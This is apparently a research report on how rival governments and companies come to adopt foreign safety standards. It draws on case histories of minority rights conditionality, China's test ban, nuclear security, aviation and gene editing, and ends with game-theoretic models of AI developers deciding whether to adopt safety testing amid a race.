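Governments sometimes directly ask other governments to change, either by arguing or by attaching rewards or penalties. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley, 2004) compares the two methods in 1990s disputes over the treatment of Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia and ethnic Hungarians in Slovakia and Romania. The EU, the Council of Europe (which promotes human rights) and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE, a security forum) wanted these minorities to be treated better.

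Kelley interviewed 76 people and divided the disputes into 64 cases by issue and government. In some cases no organization intervened. In others the organizations relied on visits, letters, advice, praise and public criticism, which correspond to Johnston's persuasion and social influence. In the rest they also made EU or Council of Europe membership depend on the change. She then judged whether the resulting law met international standards. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* gives these counts:

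| Method | Met the standard | Partly met it | Did not meet it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No involvement | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion and social influence only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| The same, plus conditional membership | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

On these counts, persuasion was hardly better than doing nothing, but the comparison is a little unfair because the organizations concentrated on the hardest disputes. Domestic opposition was strong in 15 of the 25 persuasion cases, but in only 6 of the 20 cases where outsiders did not intervene. Comparing persuasion with conditional membership is fairer, since opposition was also strong in 12 of the 19 conditional cases. Seven of those 12 laws met the standard, compared with none of the 15 strongly opposed laws where the organizations relied on persuasion. When Kelley controlled for opposition, persuasion had a significant effect, mostly where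 few politicians objected.

In Latvia, a membership condition worked where criticism alone had not. When the country regained independence, about 700,000 of its 2.6 million people had no citizenship. In 1994 nationalists proposed a quota of about 2,000 new citizens a year, which would have taken 350 years to clear the backlog. Parliament passed a law with strict quotas in June, despite repeated criticism from abroad. The Council of Europe made clear that Latvia could not join with such a law, the prime minister asked the president to send it back, and by the end of July the quotas were gone. Estonia ignored OSCE appeals from 1992 onwards to give citizenship to stateless children, but agreed in December 1998, a month after an EU progress report criticized the delay.

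Few of the politicians seem to have changed their minds. Kelley found that they rarely defended the new laws as morally right and usually explained them as a requirement for membership. Some told her that colleagues were polite to the OSCE's envoy but mocked his suggestions once he had left. Conditions were good for socialization, since the governments wanted to belong to the group and met its representatives often. Conditions are worse for American and Chinese officials, because neither side wants to join a group led by the other.

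Kelley's study is limited because she scored laws and considered enforcement only where it helped to explain an outcome. The gap Greenhill found between law and practice may therefore apply here too. The organizations also never used conditions without persuasion, and the persuaders often shaped the details of the final law. Rulers will concede a lot for membership, but not their hold on power. Conditions failed in some cases, particularly in Slovakia under Vladimir Meciar, who had a personal stake in the election laws and insisted on changing them despite objections from abroad.

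### After membership

The Council of Europe let Romania join before it had done what it promised. When the Council invited Romania in 1993, it asked for a law on national minorities as soon as possible. After joining, the government kept making promises, but in 1995 it formed a coalition with nationalist parties that killed the bill. Latvia had to change its law before joining, and did so.

None of the policies Kelley studied had been reversed when she wrote, but she did not treat this as strong evidence that the governments believed in them. Three of the four countries were about to join the EU, Romania was still waiting, and all of them had reasons not to cause trouble.

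Hungary, which is not among her four countries, is a longer test. It joined the EU in 2004. After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, his government rewrote the constitution and weakened the independence of the courts and the media. The EU could no longer withhold membership, and its other penalties were slow. In 2018 the European Parliament voted to begin a procedure that could in theory suspend Hungary's voting rights, but the vote had little effect. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023, and that December the European Commission gave the country access to about €10 billion in other funds that had been held back.

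This looks like interest rather than conviction, since the government made concessions when money again depended on it. New leaders do not fully explain the reversal, because Orbán had also been prime minister from 1998 to 2002, during much of the membership negotiations. But Hungary had built its democratic institutions largely on its own initiative after 1989, so the EU's conditions only partly explain them. Estonia joined on the same day and has kept its courts independent, so the end of conditionality made a reversal possible but not inevitable.

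### When a standard can spread without shared values

The cases suggest six conditions under which a company or government will adopt a foreign standard, whatever it thinks of the values behind it. Few cases meet all six, but adoption is more likely when more of them hold.

1. The adopter wants something, such as customers or membership, that it cannot easily get elsewhere.
2. The other side is able and willing to refuse it.
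3. Following one strict standard everywhere costs less than keeping separate versions.
4. Outsiders can observe the practice itself, as well as the law or policy that describes it.
5. The benefit comes after the change, or in instalments that can stop.
6. The standard does not threaten the adopter's hold on power, and preferably someone at home profits from it, as the German carmakers did.

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities meets some of these conditions better than others. It does not threaten a ruling party, and a developer that tests a model for one market learns most of what it needs to know for the others. But the developer can add safeguards in one country and leave them out in another. Buyers can read a published safety framework much more easily than they can tell whether anyone ran the tests properly, so the most likely failure is the one Greenhill and colleagues found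 in labour rights, where written rules spread but practice lagged behind. Offers to trade chips for safety commitments could provide the benefit in the first condition, but they would not make the tests easier to observe.

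## Case histories of arms control, nuclear security, aviation and gene editing

Foreign standards can spread through experts as well as through buyers and membership organizations. Experts can explain a danger to their counterparts abroad and show them how to reduce it. Chinese officials and scientists have had this kind of contact with foreign experts over nuclear testing, the security of nuclear materials, air safety and human gene editing. They usually learned methods through this contact, while their reasons for using those methods came from elsewhere.

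### The nuclear test ban

In the 1990s China signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, all of which it had denounced for years. Gill and Medeiros add in *Foreign and domestic influences on China's arms control and nonproliferation policies* that China wrote export controls on sensitive technology into law and that new arms control offices gained influence in Beijing.

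The test ban is the hardest of the three to explain because it appeared to harm China's own forces. By 1996 the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted about 45. A ban on all nuclear explosions would preserve that gap.

Johnston looked for mimicking, social influence and persuasion among Chinese diplomats in four forums between 1980 and 2000. He found mimicking at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which China joined in 1980. Chinese diplomats learned its routines, wrote working papers as other delegations did, and built up a staff of specialists at home to prepare them. His evidence for persuasion came from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that South-East Asian governments set up in 1994. Chinese diplomats arrived suspecting that other members would use it to criticize China. Within a few years, the few foreign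 ministry officials who handled the forum were speaking of "mutual security", and in 1997 China co-chaired a forum meeting on building confidence between armed forces.

*Social States* attributes China's decision to sign the test ban to social influence. Nobody paid China to sign or threatened it with serious penalties, and its weapons scientists stood to lose from the treaty. Chinese officials talked about the country's image as a responsible power and the embarrassment of standing apart from the developing countries it claimed to represent. The book concludes that growing contact with other governments' diplomats led Chinese officials to accept commitments that constrained their own country.

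Other writers explain China's signature differently. *Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy towards China, agrees that the treaty hurt China's nuclear programme and that Washington offered no side payments. But it attributes the result to "rhetorical entrapment", in which other governments held Beijing to its existing public commitments. This can work on a government that doesn't care what its critics think of it, so long as it dislikes being caught in a contradiction. In The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), a columnist recalled that some observers credited a material penalty, Japan's partial suspension of aid. The columnist guessed instead that China had a technical breakthrough in sight and could therefore stop testing.

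Later evidence supports part of that guess. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) draws on his years as director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1994 a senior manager at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, told him that China would certainly sign the test ban treaty, but only after a few more tests. China carried out seven between 1992 and 1996, while the United States, Russia and Britain held back. The tests gave China's designers what they needed to build lighter, smaller warheads, which later made it possible to put several on one missile.

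So self-interest explains when China signed better than it explains why China signed at all. Even after China's last tests, the treaty limited its weapons program. Hecker thinks China will find it difficult, if not impossible, to build warheads much more sophisticated than those it proved in the 1990s. India faced a similar choice, refused to sign, and tested in 1998. Concern for reputation, whether called social influence or entrapment, remains the best explanation for China's signature. Consistent with this, the Stanford University report *China and the CTBT Negotiations* says that China suspended testing partly to convince others that it would sign on time and partly to show that it was adapting to a world trend.

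The restraint has lasted about thirty years, although neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to reduce the signal. Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* reports that the organization running the worldwide monitoring network rejected the claim and said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

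China did not become more restrained about nuclear weapons in general. Its arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600, and the American government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China also refuses to join arms talks with the United States and Russia while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. It kept the promise that others can monitor, but it made no promise about the size of its arsenal. If Chinese leaders had come to value restraint for its own sake, one would expect them to limit the arsenal too.

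### The nuclear laboratories

China asked for American help with nuclear safety before Washington was willing to give it. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur and brought back a Chinese request for permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. The Energy Department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

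Civilian cooperation went further. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether any nuclear material has gone missing. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had finished long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven. They and their colleagues laid the foundation of China's safeguards system and applied it first to the country's two nuclear power plants.

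The same year, the State Department approved a programme linking the three American weapons laboratories with their Chinese counterparts. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, described the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). A group drawn from six American agencies oversaw every contact, and no money went to China. The two sides agreed to work on protecting nuclear materials, verifying treaties and controlling exports.

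The Chinese scientists chose carefully among the offers. In August 1997 the Americans held a workshop on how weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from the academy's main site at Mianyang to attend, in the same week that China's cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports. A representative of the academy said afterwards that "the government has to listen to us" on such matters. But two Chinese institutes declined a joint experiment to record tremors from mining blasts, which would have helped distinguish the blasts from nuclear tests. One said the work was outside its remit, and the other feared the data would reveal the size of China's past tests.

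The main project, a week-long demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, showed Chinese officials how sensors, alarms, measuring instruments and accounting software could work together to guard a vault of nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped to move on to the safety of the weapons themselves, but the exchange ended within a year.

A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox brought about the end of contact between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories, though it had not set out to investigate that contact. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the House created the committee in June 1998, and its inquiry extended beyond satellite exports to computers and nuclear weapons. In a report that was classified in January 1999 and made public in May, the committee accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American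 warheads and suggested that weapons scientists from the two countries were meeting without proper control. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off all dealings with the American laboratories.

The accusation was partly true. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel also thought the scientists' contacts might be valuable for nuclear safety and wanted them assessed separately. Nobody showed that the secrets had leaked through the exchange. In *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), Marco Di Capua reviewed how the programme had worked. He wrote in his summary, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, that elaborate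 controls were in place from the beginning.

Wounded pride kept the two sides apart after political tensions had eased. In late 2003 the head of the American weapons agency wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the letter to say that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange. A former head of the Chinese academy explained that the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report too. Designers honoured as national heroes found that even family and friends suspected them of stealing their success.

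Cooperation between civilian institutes recovered and achieved a good deal. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese teams improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials. Under a 2011 agreement, the two countries built a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker found security lax or non-existent at a civilian institute in 1994, and says he saw dramatic change over some 40 later visits. He believes the weapons sites learned from the civilian ones, but he can't confirm it because he lost direct contact with the weapons sites in 1999. He also helped create the programme and thinks ending it was a mistake, so he may be biased in its favour.

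The Chinese specialists did change their minds about one thing, the risk of nuclear terrorism. When Hecker first raised it in 2004, they told him it was not a problem in China. They took it seriously after several visits, workshops on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the approach of the Olympics. This changed their view of the facts rather than their values, since China's leaders had never been indifferent to a radioactive attack on Beijing. Convincing a rival that a danger is real can be enough to make it adopt a safety measure, and is far easier than changing its values.

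Official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security has since broken down again. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, blames strategic competition between the two countries. In July 2026 NTI held an unofficial dialogue between experts from both sides at the training centre. The centre is still running, and China no longer needs American help to secure its civilian sites.

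### Air safety

In the 1990s, Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world. Pasztor (2007), writing in the Wall Street Journal, blamed persistent pilot errors, unreliable maintenance and erratic government supervision, and counted 550 deaths over several years. In the spring of 2002, two crashes three weeks apart killed 241 people.

New York University's Marron Institute describes an overhaul of Chinese aviation safety that took less than a decade and consisted largely of copying good foreign rules and enforcing them. Boeing, Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported it. The plane makers wanted to sell in a fast-growing market, and passengers who fear crashes buy fewer tickets. Chinese leaders also had an economic motive, because the accidents threatened to hold back growth. Pasztor gave much of the credit to a determined Chinese regulator who used the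 foreign help.

Washington and Beijing also signed an aviation safety agreement for practical reasons. The preamble, in the FAA's *China BASA*, mentions common concerns about safe flying, the growing number of aircraft that several countries build together, and the cost of inspecting the same parts twice. Neither government had to approve of the other's politics to share these concerns.

By 2007 China's recent rate of fatal accidents was lower than America's or Europe's. Facts and Details' *Air Accidents and Safety Concerns in China*, an undated compilation, gives 0.29 accidents per million flying hours for Chinese carriers against a world average of 0.7. Incident counts improved more slowly than these rates suggest. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* reports 17 incidents that threatened Chinese passenger flights in the 1980s, 31 in the 1990s, 15 in the 2000s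 and 8 in the 2010s. More than half of those in the 1990s were hijackings, so at most 15 were accidents, about as many as in the 2000s.

The early gain therefore came from flying far more passengers without more accidents, and the number of accidents fell only later. Growth on that scale usually strains a regulator. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts* (2009) praised the Chinese authority for coping with traffic growing at twice the world average.

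The improvement has lasted. China had no fatal airliner crash between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern flight crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later, the Chinese authorities had not published a final report on the cause. China had more fully adopted the practices that keep its own passengers safe than the practice of telling other countries what went wrong.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in both civil aviation and nuclear power. He finds this puzzling and is studying it. Foreign contact alone cannot explain the record, because many countries had access to the same manuals and advisers, and some of them still have dangerous airlines.

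### Gene-edited babies

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used skills he gained in the United States to break an international norm. He took his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and did further research at Stanford. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He almost certainly knew of the norm. In 2015, *Nature* and *Science* had published warnings against such experiments, and an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had called them irresponsible. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none raised a public alarm.

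More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days, so much of the profession in China already shared the norm. But Li writes in *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology* that before 2018 China governed the field mainly by administrative rules and ethical guidelines. Chinese bioethicists writing for The Hastings Center, an American research institute, pointed out that He's breaches of those rules were not crimes. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, which they thought a ridiculous way to treat the case. China Daily (2020) reports a sentence of three years in prison, a fine of 3 million yuan and a lifetime ban on research in the field.

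The authorities then tightened the law in stages:

- In June 2019, the government issued rules on research with human genetic material, which Medical Xpress' *China tightens rules on genetic research after designer-baby scandal* (2019) covered as a response to the case.
- In 2020, the legislature added an article to the civil code that requires research on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and with ethical rules. The Hastings Center notes that scholars had long worried that those rules lacked legal force.
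- The legislature also amended the criminal code, making it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned embryo in a person or an animal.
- In July 2024, the science ministry issued a guideline that bars all clinical research involving inherited changes to the genome, as Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, reported.

Foreign criticism mattered, since the scandal embarrassed a government that was promoting Chinese science. But Chinese scientists and lawyers had wanted stronger rules before 2018, and the scandal gave them a chance to get them. The new law has lasted and become stricter. It is less certain how well it restrains individual scientists, since He Jiankui opened a new laboratory after leaving prison in 2022 and publicly proposed further work on editing embryos.

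He Jiankui's case also shows the risk of judging contact by its average effect. Most Chinese scientists who trained in America broke no such norm, but one researcher was enough to cause the harm. A norm that everyone must follow needs enforcement as well as general agreement.

### Soviet scientists and missile defence

Many supporters of dialogue between rival scientists cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. American strategists argued that if one side built such defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. A country with missile defences might also be tempted to strike first, hoping its defences could stop the few missiles its rival had left to fire back.

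Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traced this idea to a community of American experts who agreed on the theory and had influence in government. They drafted norms, worked out means of verification, and suggested when countries should review a treaty or be able to leave it. They also passed the idea on to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) studied the unofficial channels between scientists from East and West, including the Pugwash conferences. American physicists presented the case against missile defence through these channels from 1964 onwards, and some of their Soviet colleagues came to argue for it at home.

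A sceptic can explain the treaty by Soviet self-interest, without crediting the scientists. The missile defence system around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack. The United States was richer, and in 1969 the Nixon administration decided to go ahead with its own system. Moscow therefore had good reason to avoid a costly race that it would probably lose.

The order of events partly supports both sides. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument against missile defence that American leaders made at a summit. A year later his government agreed to talks on limiting both defences and offensive missiles. An arms race had looked just as expensive in 1967, so something else must have changed. The scientists' arguments may have reached the leadership by then. But in the same period Washington had announced its first deployment and the Soviet Union had nearly caught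 up in long-range missiles, which made a freeze more attractive.

The scientists probably made it easier for the American and Soviet governments to reach a deal by giving them a shared vocabulary and workable rules, but it is much less clear that they caused it. The idea behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was largely American, yet the norm did not last once American interests changed. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it had come to worry about missiles from smaller states.

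### What separates the cases

The nuclear laboratories need two rows in a comparison, because cooperation between civilian institutes and between weapons institutes had such different results.

| Case | Benefit to the adopter from safety itself | Can outsiders see compliance? | Military sensitivity | Triggering accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Small, apart from reputation | Yes, except perhaps for very small tests | High | None | China has apparently kept to it since 1996 |
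| Security at civilian nuclear sites | Large | Partly, through visits and inspections | Moderate | None in China; the 2001 attacks in the United States | Lasted |
| Safety and security at weapons sites | Large | Hardly at all | Very high | None | Exchange ended in 1999; later practice unknown |
| Air safety | Very large | Yes, crashes are public | Low | Crashes up to 2002 | Lasted |
| Gene editing | Moderate, mainly avoiding scandal | Only once someone reveals the work | Low | The births of 2018 | Law tightened up to 2024 |
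| Soviet limits on missile defence | Large savings | Yes, from satellites | High | None | Lasted until the American withdrawal in 2002 |

In air safety and at civilian nuclear sites, the practices that lasted also benefited those who adopted them. At weapons sites, that benefit was not enough. China had as much reason as anyone to prevent the theft or accidental explosion of a warhead, and its scientists asked for help, but secrecy and suspicion on both sides stopped the exchange. The test ban and the missile treaty covered some of the most sensitive weapons in existence, yet both held for decades. Seismic stations and satellites could check compliance from a distance, so neither government had to admit foreigners to its laboratories. Safety practices that take place entirely inside a secret building, including much of the testing of advanced AI models, cannot be checked that way.

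Accidents seem to speed up the adoption of safety rules, but only when the harm is public. Passengers' families and foreign airlines notice a crash, and He Jiankui announced his gene-editing experiment himself, but a government can hide a lapse at a weapons site. It also helps to have an existing rule to copy. After 2002, the Chinese aviation authority could borrow from American and international rulebooks, and after 2018, lawmakers could give legal force to a norm that scientists had agreed on three years earlier.

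A single accident may not be enough to bring about reform. Chinese airliners crashed repeatedly for more than a decade before the authorities completed their overhaul of aviation safety. The response can also be narrow. After He Jiankui implanted edited embryos, China's criminal code singled out that act. Spy scandals can destroy cooperation. The Cox Report followed one, and the politicians who reacted to it cut off work on nuclear security along with all other cooperation.

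A foreign disaster can also serve as a trigger if someone explains how it applies at home. After the attacks of 2001, it took several years of meetings to convince Chinese nuclear specialists that they were also at risk. Unofficial contact may be most useful for helping experts learn from other countries' disasters before their own country has one.

These cases don't show how often rivals adopt a safety norm after contact with foreign experts, because they aren't a random sample. Scholars wrote about the test ban because China's signature was surprising, and Ding took up aviation because the record puzzled him. People tend not to write books about contacts that led to nothing. Several of the witnesses also took part in the events and believed in the work. The overall success rate could therefore be low, even though a government adopted at least part of a standard in five cases.

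The most reliable comparison is within the nuclear case, because the two countries, the period and the subject are the same. American experts taught similar methods to Chinese civilian and weapons institutes in the 1990s, and after 1999 only the civilian work continued. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Cox Report had accused the weapons scientists and largely spared the civilian ones. The two groups therefore differed in both military sensitivity and wounded pride, and we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed to the end of the weapons work.

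## A model of when a rival adopts safety measures out of self-interest

China had its own reasons to make its airliners and civilian nuclear sites safer, and could act on them without sharing American values. A small model helps specify when such self-interest is enough for an AI developer to adopt safety measures, and what outsiders can change when it is not. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate how the incentives interact but not how strong they are for any real company.

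### The adoption inequality

Two developers each decide whether to adopt a safety measure, such as testing new models for dangerous capabilities and fixing what the tests find. Their choice depends on three quantities, all in the same unit:

- *b* is the benefit to a developer of its own added safety, which is the cut in its chance of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause it.
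- *c* is the cost of the measure, mainly staff and computing time.
- *d* is the value of the lead that a developer loses if its rival does not adopt, since testing delays a release. The rival gains the same amount.

If the rival does not adopt, a developer gets *b* − *c* − *d* by adopting and 0 by doing nothing. If the rival does adopt, a developer gets *b* − *c* by adopting and *d* by holding out and taking the lead. In both cases adopting pays when

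*b* − *c* > *d*

Suppose the measure cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and an accident would cost the developer 500. Then *b* is 0.02 × 500, or 10. With *c* at 6 and *d* at 8, the left side is only 4, so adopting does not pay. One developer's results are:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | 4 | −4 |
| Developer does not adopt | 8 | 0 |

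Holding out is better by 4 in each column, so neither developer adopts and both end up with 0, although each would have 4 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with similar assumptions, in which safe developers give up some payoff and move more slowly, while only unsafe ones risk an accident.

Some writers deny that AI rivals face such a dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a matrix of this kind for two actors racing to build artificial general intelligence, then argues that racing is in neither one's interest because it increases several risks, the prize may be smaller than racers think, and one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the terms used here, the paper's claim is that *b* is larger than the racers believe, *d* may be smaller, and the rival's choice depends partly on one's own.

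The dilemma also depends on the holdout gaining everything the adopter loses. If customers are slow to switch and the holdout gains only 3, adopting is better when the rival adopts (4 against 3) and worse when it does not (−4 against 0). Each developer will then do whatever it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same pattern in a model of two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that ends both their profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answering "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. His answer did not commit him to anything, but it is what a developer in this position would say.

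### Three ways to make adoption pay

Research exchange, dialogue and trade can each tip the example by changing one term.

| Channel | What changes | Benefit plus reward, minus cost | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 |
| Research exchange | Cost falls from 6 to 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 |
| Dialogue | Perceived cut in accidents rises from 2 points to 3 | 15 − 6 = 9 | 8 |
| Trade | Customers pay adopters 5 more | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 | 8 |

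Through research exchange, a developer can copy tests that others have already designed and paid for. Through dialogue, it may learn that testing prevents more accidents than it had thought. Trade can reward testing, as it rewarded the German carmakers, who met California's limits in order to sell there. For the developer to adopt testing, the cost has to fall below 2, the perceived cut has to exceed 2.8 points, or the reward has to exceed 4.

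None of this changes what the developer wants, since it counts the loss from an accident as 500 throughout. A developer that came to care about strangers harmed by its models might count the loss as 750. That would also raise *b* to 15 and would look the same to an outside observer.

The three changes differ in how long they last. A developer keeps the methods it has learned, and it keeps a belief about risk until new evidence contradicts it. A market reward lasts only while the customers remain. Each change alone leaves a margin of only 1, so it would fail if fiercer competition raised *d* from 8 to 10. Any two together would still be enough, since they bring the left side to at least 14.

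In dialogue, the listener also has reason to suspect the persuader of exaggerating, because the persuader gains 8 if only the listener adopts the measure. A persuader that has already adopted the measure is easier to believe.

Fear of losing the lead may also influence people more than the risk does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they also increased the player's private risk, which could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Based on the experiment and an accompanying model, the paper attributes unsafe play to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not to risk preferences alone. The participants were not running AI companies, so this is only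 suggestive.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also lead a firm to delay a release so that it can learn from its rival's experience. For such a firm *d* is small or even negative, so it loses little by taking time for a safety measure.

### When an accident harms both sides

So far the model has assumed that an accident hurts only the developer that caused it. Now suppose an accident at either developer costs each of them 500, perhaps because the public turns against AI or because the harm is physical and widespread. The rival's adoption is then worth an extra 10 to a developer. If both adopt, each gets 10 + 10 − 6, or 14. A developer that holds out while its rival adopts gets 10 + 8, or 18.

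Holding out is still better by 4. A developer benefits from its rival's caution whether or not it is cautious itself, so the shared harm does not affect its decision and the inequality is unchanged. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes the same gap among competing laboratories, each of which bears only part of the danger its own speed adds.

Shared harm does make a deal more valuable, raising the gain from adopting together from 4 to 14. It also gives each developer a selfish reason to help the other. If one gives away testing methods that cut its rival's cost to 1, the rival adopts, and the giver gains 10 from the rival's safety even if it receives nothing in return. Developers can also trade knowledge for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) show in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader and a laggard can sometimes avoid a race through a self-enforcing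 pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, this works only if the gap between them is in a middle range.

A catastrophe that ruins both developers would also destroy the value of any lead. If the chance of one is *p*, a lead otherwise worth 8 is worth about 8 × (1 − *p*). In the example, adopting safety measures becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 50 per cent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, studies this effect with two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and firms risk disaster when the more advanced one gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At moderate levels both racing and restraint are stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Faster progress in safety and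 more patient firms both favour restraint. Firms can choose restraint without caring about the public, but they need to believe that the danger to themselves is large.

### Formal models of AI races

In the example, each developer either adopts a measure or does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams give up safety in small steps. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

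Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the prize arrives only if the AI is safe. Against this gain of *εse*/*μ* stands a loss of *ε*/*n*, since the team would have won anyway one time in *n* and has now made that win more dangerous. The two balance when

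*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving enmity removes the risk altogether, while five teams at full enmity raise it to 80 per cent. The gain from cutting safety plays the part of *d* here, and the added risk plays the part of *b*. Engagement that made two rivals less hostile would therefore help even if their values stayed far apart, because each would mind losing less.

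Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with *μ* at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches the opposite conclusion. When firms hide their internal capabilities, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and react to what they see. Real developers revise their plans constantly, so the second model seems closer to their situation. But transparency can do harm even when firms can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, quick detection means each firm loses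 little by waiting until the other has stopped, which can destroy an outcome in which both would have stopped at once.

Rivals are rarely equal, and the one behind may have the most to lose from caution. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind tends to wait if it is far behind or only mildly hostile. If it is hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning, it deploys early, and the danger falls if it catches up.

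Later models separate adopting safety measures from slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In Gan's model of three laboratories, racing takes them through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and a common rule on research spending would extend it to 69 months. Gan starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe under racing, which is a scenario figure from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers that to 54 per cent, while the common rule lowers it to 4 per cent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but a norm such as testing could spread to every developer and still leave most of the danger in place.

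Research exchange might slow the race more directly. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In the terms used here, *d* would be zero. Gan adds that real releases are delayed and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

### Safer technology and bolder choices

Better safety methods can also lead a developer to take more risk, an effect economists call risk compensation. Suppose a developer can release a cautious model with a 1 per cent chance of an accident, or a more powerful one that would earn 20 more but has a 6 per cent chance. The extra 5 percentage points of risk carry an expected loss of 25, so it releases the cautious model. Then a rival shares a method that cuts the powerful model's risk to 4 per cent. The expected loss from the extra risk falls to 15, so the developer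 releases the powerful model and is better off by 5. The chance of an accident rises from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If an accident harms the rival as much as the developer, the rival is worse off by 15.

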